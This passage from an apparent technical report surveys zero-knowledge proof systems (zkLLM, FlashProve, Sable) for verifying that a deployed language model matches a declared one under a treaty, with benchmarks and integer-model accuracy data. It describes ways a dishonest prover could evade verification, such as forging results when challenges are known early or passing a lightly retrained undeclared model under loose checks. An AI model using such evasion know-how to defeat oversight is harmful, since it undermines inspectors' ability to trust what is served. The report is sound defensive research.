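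The lookup counts can also wrap around. If a prover looks up the same false value exactly p times, its fractions add up to p/(Z − a), which is zero in the field, so the false value disappears from the sum. A text of 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times p, so *Sable* splits them into groups of at most 2³⁰ and counts each group separately.

### Settling the claim about the weights

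The worked example ended with the claim W(3, 7) = 39, which the inspector cannot check because she does not have W. A polynomial commitment solves this with a short value that fixes the polynomial and lets the prover later show what it equals at any point without sending the polynomial itself. The model commitment must be a polynomial commitment, or the prover must link it to one.

One family uses pairings, operations on elliptic curves that can check a product of two hidden numbers. A setup procedure picks a secret number τ and publishes enough for anyone to compute g^(f(τ)), the commitment to a polynomial f. If f(z) = v, then X − z divides f(X) − v exactly, so the prover commits to the quotient and the inspector checks the division with one pairing equation. This proof, called an opening, can be as short as 48 bytes. But anyone who knows τ can open a commitment to a false value. Rival states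 could create τ together in a ceremony that stays secure as long as one participant destroys its share, so each state would have to trust only itself.

Discrete-log commitments need no secret. They extend the Pedersen commitment to a long list of weights, c = g₁^w₁ · g₂^w₂ · …, with one public number for each weight, and each round of the opening proof halves the list. Wang's proofs are under 4 kilobytes for each half of a layer and about 83 kilobytes for twelve layers. The drawback is that the inspector's checking takes longer for wider layers. In Wang's tests, the checking time for attention grew from 13 milliseconds to 3.4 seconds as the width of the layer rose from 16 to 256.

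Hash-based commitments use a Reed–Solomon code, the kind of code that lets a scratched CD play. The prover treats a column of 2²³ weights as the coefficients of a polynomial, computes its values at 2²⁴ points, and puts these values in a Merkle tree. Two different columns can agree at fewer than half of the points. To open the commitment, the prover folds the polynomial repeatedly. Each fold separates the coefficients in even positions from those in odd positions and combines them as

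(1 − r)·even + r·odd.

Folding follows the rule of the multilinear extension. Folding the first column of W in the example, (2, 5), with r = 3 gives −2·2 + 3·5 = 11, which is W(3, 0). After the prover has folded in every random number, the one remaining value is the extension's value at the chosen point. The prover commits to folded tables along the way, and the inspector compares them at random positions. In *Sable* the prover must also solve a puzzle that takes about a billion hashes before it learns the positions, so trying again for better positions takes a lot of computation.

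| | Pairing | Discrete log | Hash-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret setup | Usually | No | No |
| Proof size | Smallest | Kilobytes | Megabytes |
| Prover's arithmetic | Slow, on elliptic curves | Slow, on elliptic curves | Fast, small numbers and hashes |
| Soundness against a large quantum computer | No | No | Believed so |

The hash-based family of proof systems looks like the best fit for a treaty. *Sable*'s proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 MiB, so 300 a day would come to about 42 gigabytes, which an inspectorate can store. The prover's speed and trust in the setup matter more to it than proof size.

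If the proof's size matters, a second proof can show that the first one passes its check. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) composes proofs this way for a version of the DeepSeek model, which gives a constant proof size with no trusted setup. For *Sable*, the second proof would have to cover 4.2 million steps of a hash function, and Solberg has so far built only the part that handles the hashing.

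### Choosing the challenges and hiding the answers

In the worked example the inspector chose the challenges 3, 5 and 7. In a non-interactive proof the Fiat–Shamir hash generates them, and the prover must fix everything a challenge tests before that challenge is generated. If the prover knew r = 3 and s = 5 before it fixed C, it could change the first entry from 20 to 5 and the last from 34 to 42. The first change lowers C(3, 5) by 8·15 and the second raises it by 15·8, so the false matrix would pass. *Sable* first hashes the sampling rule, the model commitment, the model's other constants, the prompt and the reply. It then hashes every commitment to the tables before it draws the Z for the lookups. One proof uses about a million challenges, and implementers of other proof systems have made proofs forgeable by leaving a single value out of the hash.

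The example also leaks. From W(3, 7) = 39 the inspector learns that

12·W₀₀ − 14·W₀₁ − 18·W₁₀ + 21·W₁₁ = 39 (modulo 101),

and four independent equations of this kind would give her the whole matrix. The polynomial g reveals something too. A zero-knowledge proof hides both behind random numbers.

To hide g, the prover first commits to a random polynomial, say h(k) = 20 + 50k + 9k², and states that h(0) + h(1) = 99. The inspector picks a random multiplier, such as 2, and the prover sends g + 2h = 14 + 36k + 100k² in place of g. Modulo 101, its values at 0 and 1 add up to 63, which equals 67 + 2·99. The inspector can check the sum as before, but the coefficients she sees are random apart from that sum.

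The final values W(3, 7) and X(7, 5) must be hidden separately. With Pedersen commitments, the prover can keep both numbers inside commitments and prove that their product is right. In a hash-based scheme, the prover can add random coefficients to each column of weights before encoding it. The positions the inspector opens then look random, as long as she opens no more of them than there are random coefficients. Repeated openings use up this randomness, which is probably why FlashProve's commitment can serve only a limited number of batches.

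### The first systems and what replaced them

zkCNN (2021) adapted sumcheck and GKR to convolutions, the sliding filters of image-recognition networks. The language models discussed here have no convolutions, so their provers use the matrix-product identity instead, but they still pass claims backwards through the layers, as zkCNN does.

ZKML (2024) took a more general approach and compiled models into circuits for Halo2, an existing proof system. For GPT-2, *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaced Halo2 with methods designed for the layers of a language model, and reports a speed-up of about 185 times. Wang still builds on Halo2 but proves each layer separately, with commitments to the numbers that pass between layers, so that many machines can work at once. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides the work by operation instead. Each operation gets its own non-interactive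 proof, which the prover can reuse in models with other architectures.

zkLLM (2024) combined sumcheck, lookups and a special protocol for attention, and proved models with up to 13 billion weights. *Sable* and FlashProve have since replaced its large prime and elliptic-curve commitment with small fields and hashes. Solberg puts the gain at 40 to 64 times less proving time for each weight and token, without zero knowledge.

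### One token or a whole reply

The steps so far prove the scores the model gives each possible next token. The proof must also show that the operator chose the reply according to those scores. If the rule is to take the highest score, the prover compares the chosen token's score with every other token's score in the vocabulary.

If the model samples at random, the randomness becomes part of the statement to be proved. Suppose three tokens have sampling weights of 4,096, 2,000 and 904, which add up to 7,000. A random number of 0.7 picks the point 4,900. The second token covers the range from 4,096 to 6,096, so it is the only valid choice, and two inequalities prove it. *Sable* derives the random number from a seed, which is a hash of the inspector's own random number, the model commitment, the prompt and the sampling rule.

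The inspector can supply the random number only if she sends the prompt herself, not if she asks about a reply that a user received last week. To cover such replies, the state can commit to a secret sampling key in advance and derive each reply's randomness from the key and the request. Song commits to such a key along with the model, but the randomness also depends on a number that the server picks. Song does not try to stop a provider from trying several numbers and keeping the reply it prefers. This is a minor weakness for the inspector, since all of those replies would still come from the declared model.

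Under the stopping rule, no token before the last may be a stop token, and the last must either be a stop token or bring the reply to its maximum length. According to Solberg, FlashProve checks neither the stopping rule nor random sampling.

FlashProve's default proof covers even less, showing only that one token is the declared model's top choice after a given stretch of text. An undeclared model could have written that text. Many models would also choose the same token, just as almost any model would continue "the United States of" with "America". One such proof is therefore very weak evidence of which model wrote the reply.

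Proving the whole reply takes little more arithmetic than proving only its last token, because the forward pass covers the same positions in both cases. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token reply in Qwen2.5-32B, computing the scores at the other 199 positions adds about 0.4 percent more multiplications and about 30 million comparisons.

The harder problem is that the integer model and the 16-bit model that users normally get do not always choose the same token. The inspector can insist that every token match if the data centre serves the integer model itself, as Solberg requires, but this check would reject many genuine replies from the 16-bit model. FlashProve has an optional mode that covers every token of a stored reply, with a looser test than requiring each token to be the model's top choice. But a test loose enough to accept the 16-bit model's replies may also accept text from an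 undeclared model, especially one that the state made by training a declared model a little further.

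## Benchmarks: how fast whole-model proofs are

The usual baseline is zkLLM, which in 2024 took 803 seconds to prove a forward pass of LLaMA-2-13B over 2,048 tokens. It ran on one A100, a common data-centre chip, and needed another 986 seconds to commit to the model's 13 billion weights. The proof was under 200 kilobytes and hid the weights, so zkLLM offered part of what the inspector wants. It covered the forward pass but not the operator's choice of tokens.

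zkLLM takes about half an hour to commit to a model and prove a single pass over 2,048 positions, which covers a whole text of about that length. Some later papers have made it look far slower. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on statistical checks of inference that need less computation, repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days of commitment and 18 days of proving. The estimate multiplies both of zkLLM's times by 2,000, as if every token needed its own commitment and proof, but the state commits to a model only once and one proof covers the whole reply.

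In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured six provers themselves and found that zkLLM took about 1.9 times as long as its paper reports. At that ratio, the reported 803 seconds would become 25 minutes. An inspectorate that plans its capacity from published figures should probably allow for proofs taking twice as long.

Several other systems have proved only much smaller models, often on ordinary processors. zkGPT takes 21.8 seconds for GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. Xia and colleagues infer from the sizes of its matrices that the input was 32 tokens long, which would be 0.68 seconds per token. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) covers all the generated tokens of a reply in one proof. It proves 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for the 270-million-weight version of Gemma 3, and checking takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds.

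*DiFR* reports that ZKTorch, a compiler that generates proofs for many kinds of model, handled models up to LLaMA-2-7B but took about 2,646 seconds per token. NanoZK does better on proof size and checking time. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), a survey posted on GitHub, reports that NanoZK takes 24 milliseconds to check a layer and that its proofs are about 70 times smaller than those of EZKL, an older general-purpose tool. But checking takes longer for wider layers, and Wang's 3.4-second measurement for attention was at only a third of GPT-2's width.

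None of these systems handles a model close to those a treaty would cover. Two systems from November 2026 come much closer. FlashProve handles a far larger model and hides its weights, while *Sable* proves more about each reply but does not hide the weights.

### FlashProve

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on a public 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, which they converted to an integer model. The test machine had 24 processor cores and one H100 chip with 80 GB of memory. They aimed for 128-bit security, meaning that forging a proof should take about 2¹²⁸ steps.

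Proving Maverick, a 400-billion-weight model, on one chip depends on leaving most of the weights out of the computation. In layers with experts, the model sends each token to one of 128 experts and to one shared expert. According to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese news article that draws on Anthropic's technical report, the prover records only the arithmetic of the experts that ran and proves that the router picked the right ones. Proving time therefore grows with the number of active parameters, which is 16 billion for Maverick. The weights take up about 232 GB of the host computer's memory, and the prover loads them onto the chip a piece at a time. The proof hides the weights, the intermediate values and the choice of experts, but the architecture is public.

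The prover can also handle up to 64 requests in one batch. The requests share the queries that check the weight commitment, and the chip works on parts of several proofs at once. This makes a large difference:

- One request of 1,024 tokens takes about 58 seconds, or 17.6 tokens per second.
- A batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds, or 110 tokens per second. Each request then takes 9.3 seconds of the chip's time.
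- A batch of 64 reaches 123 tokens per second, according to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, but Anthropic's performance guide marks this size as unreliable on 80 GB cards.

So 24 requests are enough to get most of the gain. An inspector who asks for proofs of scattered replies should let the state collect the replies and prove them together, since she rarely needs a proof within a minute.

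Each request gets its own proof. Pogorelec reports that checking one takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on a single thread. Because the extra threads help so little, an inspector with a 24-core machine would do better to check 24 proofs at once. If memory allows, she could check about one proof per second, or 300 in around five minutes.

The figure of 110 tokens per second counts every token the prover processes, but in the default mode each proof checks only one token of output. A batch of 24 therefore checks 24 tokens in 223 seconds, or one every 9.3 seconds. 孙 reports no measurable change in proving time in the optional mode that checks a whole reply, so an inspector has little reason to accept the default. The reported rate in the optional mode is 39.1 checked reply tokens per second, which implies that replies made up about 360 of the 1,024 tokens in each request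 of that test.

FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens, including both prompt and reply. The earlier example of a 1,000-token prompt with a 200-token reply has 1,199 positions and would not fit. Most of the work governments are likely to worry about, such as long reasoning or an agent's work on a large codebase, would not fit either.

Even so, the progress on this model is large. The only earlier proof of it took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, as Constantin reports from Anthropic's post. That proof came from VerInf, an open-source system running on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer. According to 孙, the proof was 93.6 GB, and checking it took 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores, longer than producing it. FlashProve's proof is about 5,000 times smaller, and a single request takes about 900 times less time. An H100 is much more powerful than the DGX Spark's chip, which explains part of the speed-up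 but not the smaller proof.

### Sable

Solberg ran *Sable* on one RTX PRO 6000, a graphics card with 96 GB of memory, and proved all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B. The proof for one text of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds. It covers the whole reply, and one processor core checked it in about 19 seconds.

The replies in these tests were only 16 tokens long and followed prompts of random tokens. Solberg says that proving time depends on the total length of prompt and reply, and hardly at all on how much of it is reply. A prompt of ordinary text took 92.3 seconds, almost the same as one of random tokens, because the prover commits to and checks every row of its tables whatever the row contains. Random sampling adds only 304 lookups to a proof that already has 108 billion.

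Batching helps here too. One proof covering four texts of 4,096 tokens took 253 seconds, 2.7 times as long as a proof for one text. A single text of 16,384 tokens, the same total, took longer (398 seconds) because attention compares pairs of tokens, and the long text has four times as many pairs as the four shorter ones combined.

Memory limits how much text the prover can handle. It ran out of memory on eight texts of 4,096 tokens and on one text of 32,768 tokens. The reported times exclude the roughly 24 minutes a new machine takes to compile the prover's programs, which happens only once, and the slower first proof each time the prover starts. Neither would matter much to an inspectorate that runs the prover every day.

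*Sable* is less efficient on mixtures of experts, relative to the number of parameters used per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3.3 billion parameters per token, a tenth of what Qwen2.5-32B uses, but a proof for 4,096 tokens still took 84.7 seconds. Qwen3-32B, a dense model of similar total size, took 121.8 seconds. Solberg lists more efficient proofs of large mixtures of experts as future work. This is a handicap for treaty use, since many large models are now mixtures of experts.

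*Sable*'s lack of zero knowledge is the greater obstacle, and the published times don't show how fast it would be with zero knowledge added. Solberg plans to wrap each proof in a second one, with zero-knowledge outer layers. Measurements of the hashing part suggest it would take about 5.5 seconds for a 4,096-token proof, or 6 percent of the main proof's time. Solberg estimates about 10 percent for the whole first layer of wrapping, but this is a projection because the zero-knowledge layers haven't been built yet. The estimate suggests that hiding the weights need not multiply the proving time, as does FlashProve's speed with zero knowledge included.

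### Overhead depends on the baseline

Proving overhead is the computing time needed to prove an inference divided by the time needed to run it. Anthropic gives 70 to 95 for FlashProve and Solberg gives 41 to 50 for *Sable*. The two ranges use different denominators, so the roughly twofold gap between them doesn't show that *Sable* is twice as efficient.

Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, running Maverick in an 8-bit floating-point format on eight H100s. For the same 24 requests, the proofs took 223 chip-seconds, about 72 times as much as vLLM's roughly 3.1. At the heaviest load Anthropic tested, the factor rose to 94 because vLLM used its chips more efficiently.

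Accounts of this result differ on what vLLM was doing in those 3.1 seconds. Constantin describes the baseline as running the model normally, and Razzaq describes it as plain vLLM inference. 孙 and Song say more specifically that it was prefill without generation. Song, who puts the range at 71 to 93, argues from it that the overhead of proving the full computation is too high and that providers should prove random samples of it.

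Prefill is a fair baseline for FlashProve's default proof, which covers a single token after a given text. Serving a longer reply also requires generation, which uses much more chip time per token than prefill, so the overhead for a real reply would be lower than 72. Proving each request separately would raise the overhead to roughly 450, because proving one request alone takes about six times as much chip time as proving it in a batch of 24.

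In Solberg's measurements, the overhead of the same 92.5-second proof ranges from 50 to about 200, depending on which ordinary run it is compared with. *Sable*'s own serving engine takes 1.86 seconds to process the prompt and generate 16 tokens, so the overhead is 50. SGLang, another common serving program, does the same work in about 1.06 seconds with 8-bit floating-point weights, which raises the overhead to almost 90. Counting only SGLang's prefill, as Anthropic did with vLLM, reduces the time to 0.46 seconds and raises the overhead to about 200.

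The overhead also depends on the length of the reply. SGLang took about 0.04 seconds for each generated token in this test. If 200 of the 4,096 tokens were part of the reply, it would need about 8.4 seconds, and the overhead would be 11. That figure is too low, because a chip that generates text for one user at a time is largely idle. Busy servers generate for many users together and spend far less chip time on each token. Prefill on a busy machine is the strictest of these baselines, so FlashProve's overhead of 72 to 94 was measured against a stricter baseline than *Sable*'s 41 to 50.

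The overhead figures also leave out the extra serving time that *Sable* requires. Its check is exact, so the data centre has to serve the integer model to everyone, not only to the inspector. The serving engine for that model takes 0.8 seconds longer than SGLang on the test request, nearly all of it in prefill. Over about 115 such requests, the extra time equals the time needed to prove one reply. If the inspector audits a smaller share of replies than that, the slower serving adds more time than the proofs do. The state also has to accept the integer model's loss of accuracy.

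Either system is fast enough to audit a sample on models of this size. FlashProve could prove 300 requests a day in 13 batches, using one H100 for about 48 minutes. *Sable* could prove 300 texts of 4,096 tokens, four at a time, in a little over five hours on one card. But to prove every reply, a state would need dozens of proving chips for each chip that serves users.

### A common scale

Raw proving times cannot be ranked, because the systems prove different amounts of computation on different chips. Xia and colleagues collected reported figures for a range of systems and warn against comparing them directly, since they also differ in security level, number format and input length. Dividing the proving time by the number of tokens and by the active parameters, in billions, removes the two largest differences. For zkLLM this gives

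803 s / (2,048 × 13) = 0.030 s,

or 30 milliseconds for each token and billion parameters.

| System and model | Active parameters | Tokens | Chip | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Hides weights | Milliseconds per token and billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, LLaMA-2-13B | 13 billion | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | Under 200 kB | Seconds | Yes | 30 |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 16.15 billion | 1,024 | H100 | 58 s | 18.8 MB | 17–21 s | Yes | 3.5 |
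| FlashProve, batch of 24 | 16.15 billion | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 18.8 MB each | 17–21 s each | Yes | 0.56 |
| *Sable*, Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s | No | 0.71 |
| *Sable*, four texts | 32 billion | 4 × 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 253 s | 239 MiB | 27 s | No | 0.48 |
| *Sable*, one long text | 32 billion | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 398 s | 345.7 MiB | 40 s | No | 0.76 |

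On this scale, FlashProve in batches and *Sable* on dense models are about equally fast, and both are roughly 40 to 60 times as fast as zkLLM. Newer chips account for some of the difference, but the smaller fields probably account for much more. A 255-bit number fills eight 32-bit words, so multiplying two of them in the ordinary way takes 64 single-word multiplications, while multiplying two of *Sable*'s 31-bit numbers takes one. Proving time doesn't fall by the full factor of 64, because *Sable* also spends time on hashing and draws its random challenges from a larger field.

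The two newer systems are tied, but they ran on different chips, and FlashProve's time includes making the proof zero-knowledge. FlashProve's texts are also shorter, which avoids most of the attention computation. For a single request, FlashProve is about five times slower than *Sable* is for a single text. *Sable* is slower for mixtures of experts, where its proof of Qwen3-30B-A3B takes about 6.3 milliseconds on the same scale, eleven times FlashProve's best figure.

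The smaller systems are much slower on this scale. DeepProve takes about 2,800 milliseconds per token per billion parameters for GPT-2, zkGPT about 5,500, and VerInf about 3,200 for Maverick. ZKTorch's 2,646 seconds per token would be about 380,000. These numbers exaggerate how much worse the methods are, because DeepProve and zkGPT ran on ordinary processors, and a proof that covers only one token includes all the fixed work for the model's weights. The scale also ignores attention, which accounts for about half of *Sable*'s work at 16,384 tokens, so it should not be applied to much longer texts.

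Two other systems, Song's design and the one in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), are not on the scale because they prove only randomly chosen parts of a computation. *Seal, Then Sample* reports a complete run for Llama-2-70B, but that run proved five of the model's 163 pieces and had room for only eight tokens.

Attestable, a start-up that presented its system in August 2026, reports 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB. Xia and colleagues list these figures and note that they come from the company's own blog post. The speed is about 0.6 milliseconds per token per billion parameters, which is plausible because it is close to the speeds of FlashProve and *Sable*. If the figures hold, Attestable would be competitive, with smaller proofs than either system.

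An inspector could not rely on it, though. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a review of the launch, notes that Attestable calls the benchmarks alpha results. As of 12 August, the company had not published a program that others could run or said which proof system it uses, so nobody outside the company could judge whether a false statement would pass the check. The code for FlashProve and *Sable* is public, but nobody seems to have published an independent rerun of either yet.

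Much of the proving time comes from the need for secrecy. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Meta's model of the same name, lets a user check a server's matrix products with hardly any extra work for the server. With this method, a laptop gets 7 to 15 checked tokens per second from Llama 4, and a desktop with a consumer graphics card gets 24 to 33.

They contrast this with FlashProve's 58.8 seconds for a single next token. That is FlashProve's least favourable figure, since it reaches 39 tokens per second when whole replies are checked in a batch. The larger difference is that their method uses weight matrices that both sides may see. It is clearly the better choice for an open model, but a state that wants to keep its weights secret cannot use it.

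### Where the time goes

Proving takes so much longer than inference partly because it makes poor use of AI chips. These chips owe most of their speed to units that multiply matrices of low-precision numbers. Provers need exact arithmetic in a finite field, and Xia and colleagues report that until very recently provers left the matrix units unused and ran almost entirely on the chip's ordinary integer arithmetic.

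The other reason is the amount of data. A server running a model can discard each intermediate value once the next layer has used it. A prover has to commit to these values, along with the remainders and other numbers that the proof adds. For 4,096 tokens in Qwen2.5-32B, *Sable* commits to 117 billion numbers. About 34 billion of them represent weights, and the rest come to around 20 million per token.

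The weights' share shrinks as the prover handles more text at once. With four texts in one proof, the total rises to 355 billion numbers, but the weights still account for 34 billion, so their share falls from 29 to 10 percent. Xia and colleagues found the same pattern in proofs of fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a small addition to a fixed model. Opening the commitments to the fixed weights took nearly the same time for inputs of 64 tokens as for 2,048, while the work on intermediate values grew with input length. The nearly constant work on the weights is a large part of why batching is more efficient, and why proofs of short single requests look so slow on the common scale.

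Solberg also timed the phases of a proof. At 4,096 tokens, each layer takes about 0.26 seconds to compute and commit, 1.01 seconds to prove, and 0.30 seconds for the final openings. Matrix products dominate ordinary inference but not the proving phase, because sumcheck proves them with little computation. In a profile of a slightly earlier version, preparing data between the sumchecks took 268 milliseconds per layer, more than the lookups and constraints for the feed-forward part (133 milliseconds) and softmax (119 milliseconds) combined. At 16,384 tokens, four times the length, the softmax part took about ten times as long, at 1.25 seconds per layer.

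Better software would help, but parts of *Sable* already run close to the hardware's limits. Its largest sumcheck rounds for lookups use 83 to 88 percent of the card's memory bandwidth, and other rounds depend on how fast the chip can calculate. Across the six provers that Xia and colleagues measured, the slowest step varied with the proof system and the length of the input. A chip designed to speed up one operation may therefore do little to reduce total proving time.

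A chip's memory can matter more than its speed. In tests by Xia and colleagues, a fine-tuning proof for a model with 13 billion weights did not fit on a 40 GB chip but ran on an 80 GB one. Memory is also the limit for FlashProve's batches of 64 and *Sable*'s 32,768-token text. Both systems already move weights and intermediate results between the chip and the host computer, and *Sable* recomputes some values that would take too much memory to store.

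Most special hardware for proofs is designed for uses other than machine learning. Xia and colleagues reviewed twenty designs for chips and other accelerators, and only three came with a test on a machine-learning model. All three tests used convolutional networks, the kind used to recognise images, so they indicate little about how much such hardware would speed up proofs for a language model.

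## Accuracy measurements: whether the proved model is the served model

The fastest provers handle integer models, but data centres usually serve language models in floating point. If a state proves one version and serves another, even a valid proof gives the inspector little information about the reply a user received.

### Why floating point is hard to prove

A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits and drops the rest. Developers release many language models in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight binary digits. It can store 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, whereas adding the two ones together first gives 258. Chips normally add in a more precise format, which reduces these differences but does not remove them.

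The order of addition depends on the kernel, the small program that runs one operation on the chip. Kernels split long sums into pieces, and the split can depend on how many requests the server is handling at once. Yuan (2025) found that changing the batch size, the number of chips or the chip version can significantly change a model's replies. A rounding difference usually has no visible effect, because one token scores well above the others. When the top two scores are almost equal, it can change which token is chosen, and the rest of the reply may then differ too. *DiFR* cites a test in which Qwen3-235B received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different replies, although it always took the highest-scoring token.

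Engineers can remove this variation. The company Thinking Machines has published kernels whose results do not depend on the batch, and Willison, a blogger on AI software, reports that Qwen3-8B runs deterministically with them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reproduces a chip's rounding in a simulator, without changing the serving software. The operator must log the batch size for each forward pass, but most other relevant facts stay fixed. Whoever reruns the computation needs the weights, so the method suits a guarded facility better than an inspector's own machine.

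For a zero-knowledge proof, the prover must fix the order of addition and then prove every rounding. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, estimated the proving time for the seven main matrix products in one layer of Qwen2.5-14B. For a single token, they got 33.9 hours in floating point and 95 seconds in integers. Over all 48 layers, that comes to more than two months in floating point and 76 minutes in integers. For the floating-point estimate, they used an existing general-purpose method to prove eight output columns of each product, then scaled up. A specialised method might be faster, but it would need to be over a thousand times faster to match the integer time.

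Most provers use an integer model because integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as no sum grows too large.

### How far the integer model departs from the original

Solberg's conversion program applies a random rotation to the numbers inside the model, which spreads unusually large values over many positions without changing what the floating-point model computes. It then rounds the weights to 8 bits and runs the model on a short sample text to decide how much range each step needs. For Qwen2.5-32B, this takes under four minutes on one graphics card.

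Solberg compared the resulting integer models with their 16-bit originals and with versions in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. The first test used WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, cut into 145 stretches of 2,048 tokens. At each position, the models predicted the next token from the true preceding text. Perplexity measures how well they did this, and lower is better. The other two tests used 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

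| Model | Version | Same top token as 16-bit | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16-bit | – | 5.151 | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| | FP8 | 95.5% | 5.186 | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| | Integer | 86.3% | 5.580 | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16-bit | – | 7.444 | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| | FP8 | 94.8% | 7.480 | 81.9% | 94.3% |
| | Integer | 82.4% | 7.933 | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16-bit | – | 8.455 | 79.6% | 92.7% |
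| | FP8 | 95.9% | 8.484 | 79.3% | 92.2% |
| | Integer | 88.7% | 8.618 | 78.0% | 91.4% |

The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has 8.3 percent higher perplexity than the original, compared with 0.7 percent for FP8. On MMLU, the integer models lose between 1.4 and 1.6 points. A company selling access to the model would notice this loss, but a state that wants to comply with a treaty could probably tolerate it.

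Other systems have fewer published measurements. Solberg reports that FlashProve's top token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 percent of positions on one set of text from WikiText-2 and 9.4 percent on another, and that its developers ran no task benchmark. Song reports that the fixed-point model in *Seal, Then Sample* agrees with a 32-bit version at about 85 percent of positions. These figures come from different models, so they do not show which conversion method is best.

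A mismatch between the two versions' predictions is often harmless. On WikiText-2, the 16-bit version of Qwen2.5-32B predicts the actual next token 62.0 percent of the time, and the integer version 60.4 percent. They disagree at 13.7 percent of positions, but accuracy differs by only 1.6 points because in most of the disagreements, either both are wrong or each is right about as often as the other.

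If an inspector compares whole replies, the same mismatch rate makes a match very unlikely. If the two versions agreed at each position with probability 86.3 percent, independently, they would produce the same 200-token reply about once in six trillion attempts. Even the FP8 version, at 95.5 percent, would match only about once in 10,000. A model's own replies are usually more predictable than Wikipedia text, so the real odds are better, but they are still far too low for the state to serve the 16-bit model and prove its exact replies using the integer one.

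Agreement rates and benchmark scores can also fail to show changes in behaviour. On GSM8K, the integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a rambling step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. Those 527 answers were correct 89.2 percent of the time, compared with 94.2 percent for its direct answers. None of the three tests measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests. If auditors ran their safety tests on the 16-bit version, they would need to repeat them on the integer version.

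Some of the loss is avoidable. Attention compares two sets of numbers, called queries and keys, and Solberg found a better way to divide the available precision between them in the Qwen3 models. This raised MMLU scores by 2.6 and 3.0 points without adding proving time. For Qwen2.5-32B, storing queries and keys in 12 bits instead of 8 would close 37 percent of the gap in log perplexity, but Solberg estimates proofs would take 30 to 68 percent longer.

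### Results from nine models

Yoon and colleagues simulated integer arithmetic in nine language models to find out which rounding reduces accuracy most. Rounding the weights to 8 bits kept perplexity within about 1.2 times its original value. Rounding the activations, the numbers that pass through the model as it runs, to 8 bits raised perplexity more than tenfold in most models. Most models needed 12-bit or 14-bit activations to get close to their original perplexity.

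Using lookup tables of 65,536 entries for all the non-linear steps caused even larger failures in some models. Perplexity rose by a factor of 32 for Qwen2.5-14B, about 130 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and about 1,500 for Qwen2.5-7B, which makes these models useless. The GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-3B worked almost as well as before.

Yoon and colleagues traced most of the accuracy loss to the inverse square root in the step that normalises each row of numbers. At one such step in Qwen2.5-7B, the inputs ranged from 0 to about 65,461, so neighbouring table entries were almost 1 apart, and about two thirds of the inputs were so small that they rounded to zero. A table with 2²⁴ entries for this function brought perplexity back to normal. Enlarging every table would slow the proofs unnecessarily. In GPT-2 Small, enlarging two other tables to that size made proofs take 2.6 times as long.

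*Sable* also uses 8-bit activations in its matrix products, yet it loses far less accuracy than most of these simulated models. One likely reason is that Yoon and colleagues fix each scale in advance, while *Sable* chooses a new power of two for every row as the model runs and proves that choice. *Sable* also scales the input to a narrow range before looking up its inverse square root, so small inputs do not become zero. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on the conversion method. Good results on GPT-2 are also poor evidence for a larger model, so an inspectorate would need accuracy measurements for each declared model.

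### What serving the integer model costs

Solberg compared the engine that serves *Sable*'s integer model with SGLang on one graphics card, using prompts of 4,096 tokens and replies of 512.

| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | Tokens per second, one request | Tokens per second, 32 requests | Wait for first token, 32 requests | Tokens per second including the wait, 32 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer | 27.5 | 428.5 | 38.8 s | 212.9 |
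| FP8 | 25.3 | 542.0 | 14.6 s | 365.7 |
| 16-bit | 21.0 | 269.7 | 23.2 s | 195.5 |

With one request at a time, the integer model is slightly faster than FP8, because speed then depends mostly on how many bytes of weights the chip reads. With 32 requests at once, it produces 42 percent fewer tokens per second than FP8, counting the wait for the first token. A state that now serves FP8 on 10,000 chips would need about 17,200 for the same traffic. A state that now serves the 16-bit version would come out about 9 percent ahead, although that version was short of memory and could handle only about 19 requests at once.

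Most of the gap with FP8 again comes from prefill, where SGLang has well-tuned kernels and Solberg's engine processes only two texts at a time. Better software should therefore narrow the gap. The engine needs more work on mixture-of-experts models. It generates 5.0 tokens per second for a single request to Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 26.6 for Qwen3-32B, even though Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about a tenth as many parameters per token.

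### Checking the floating-point computation within a tolerance

Song's design, FlashProve-Next, leaves the model in its native number format. While the model runs, the server records the inputs and outputs of each matrix product and attention step. The prover later computes a reference result from the recorded inputs of each sampled operation and shows that the recorded output lies within a permitted distance of the reference.

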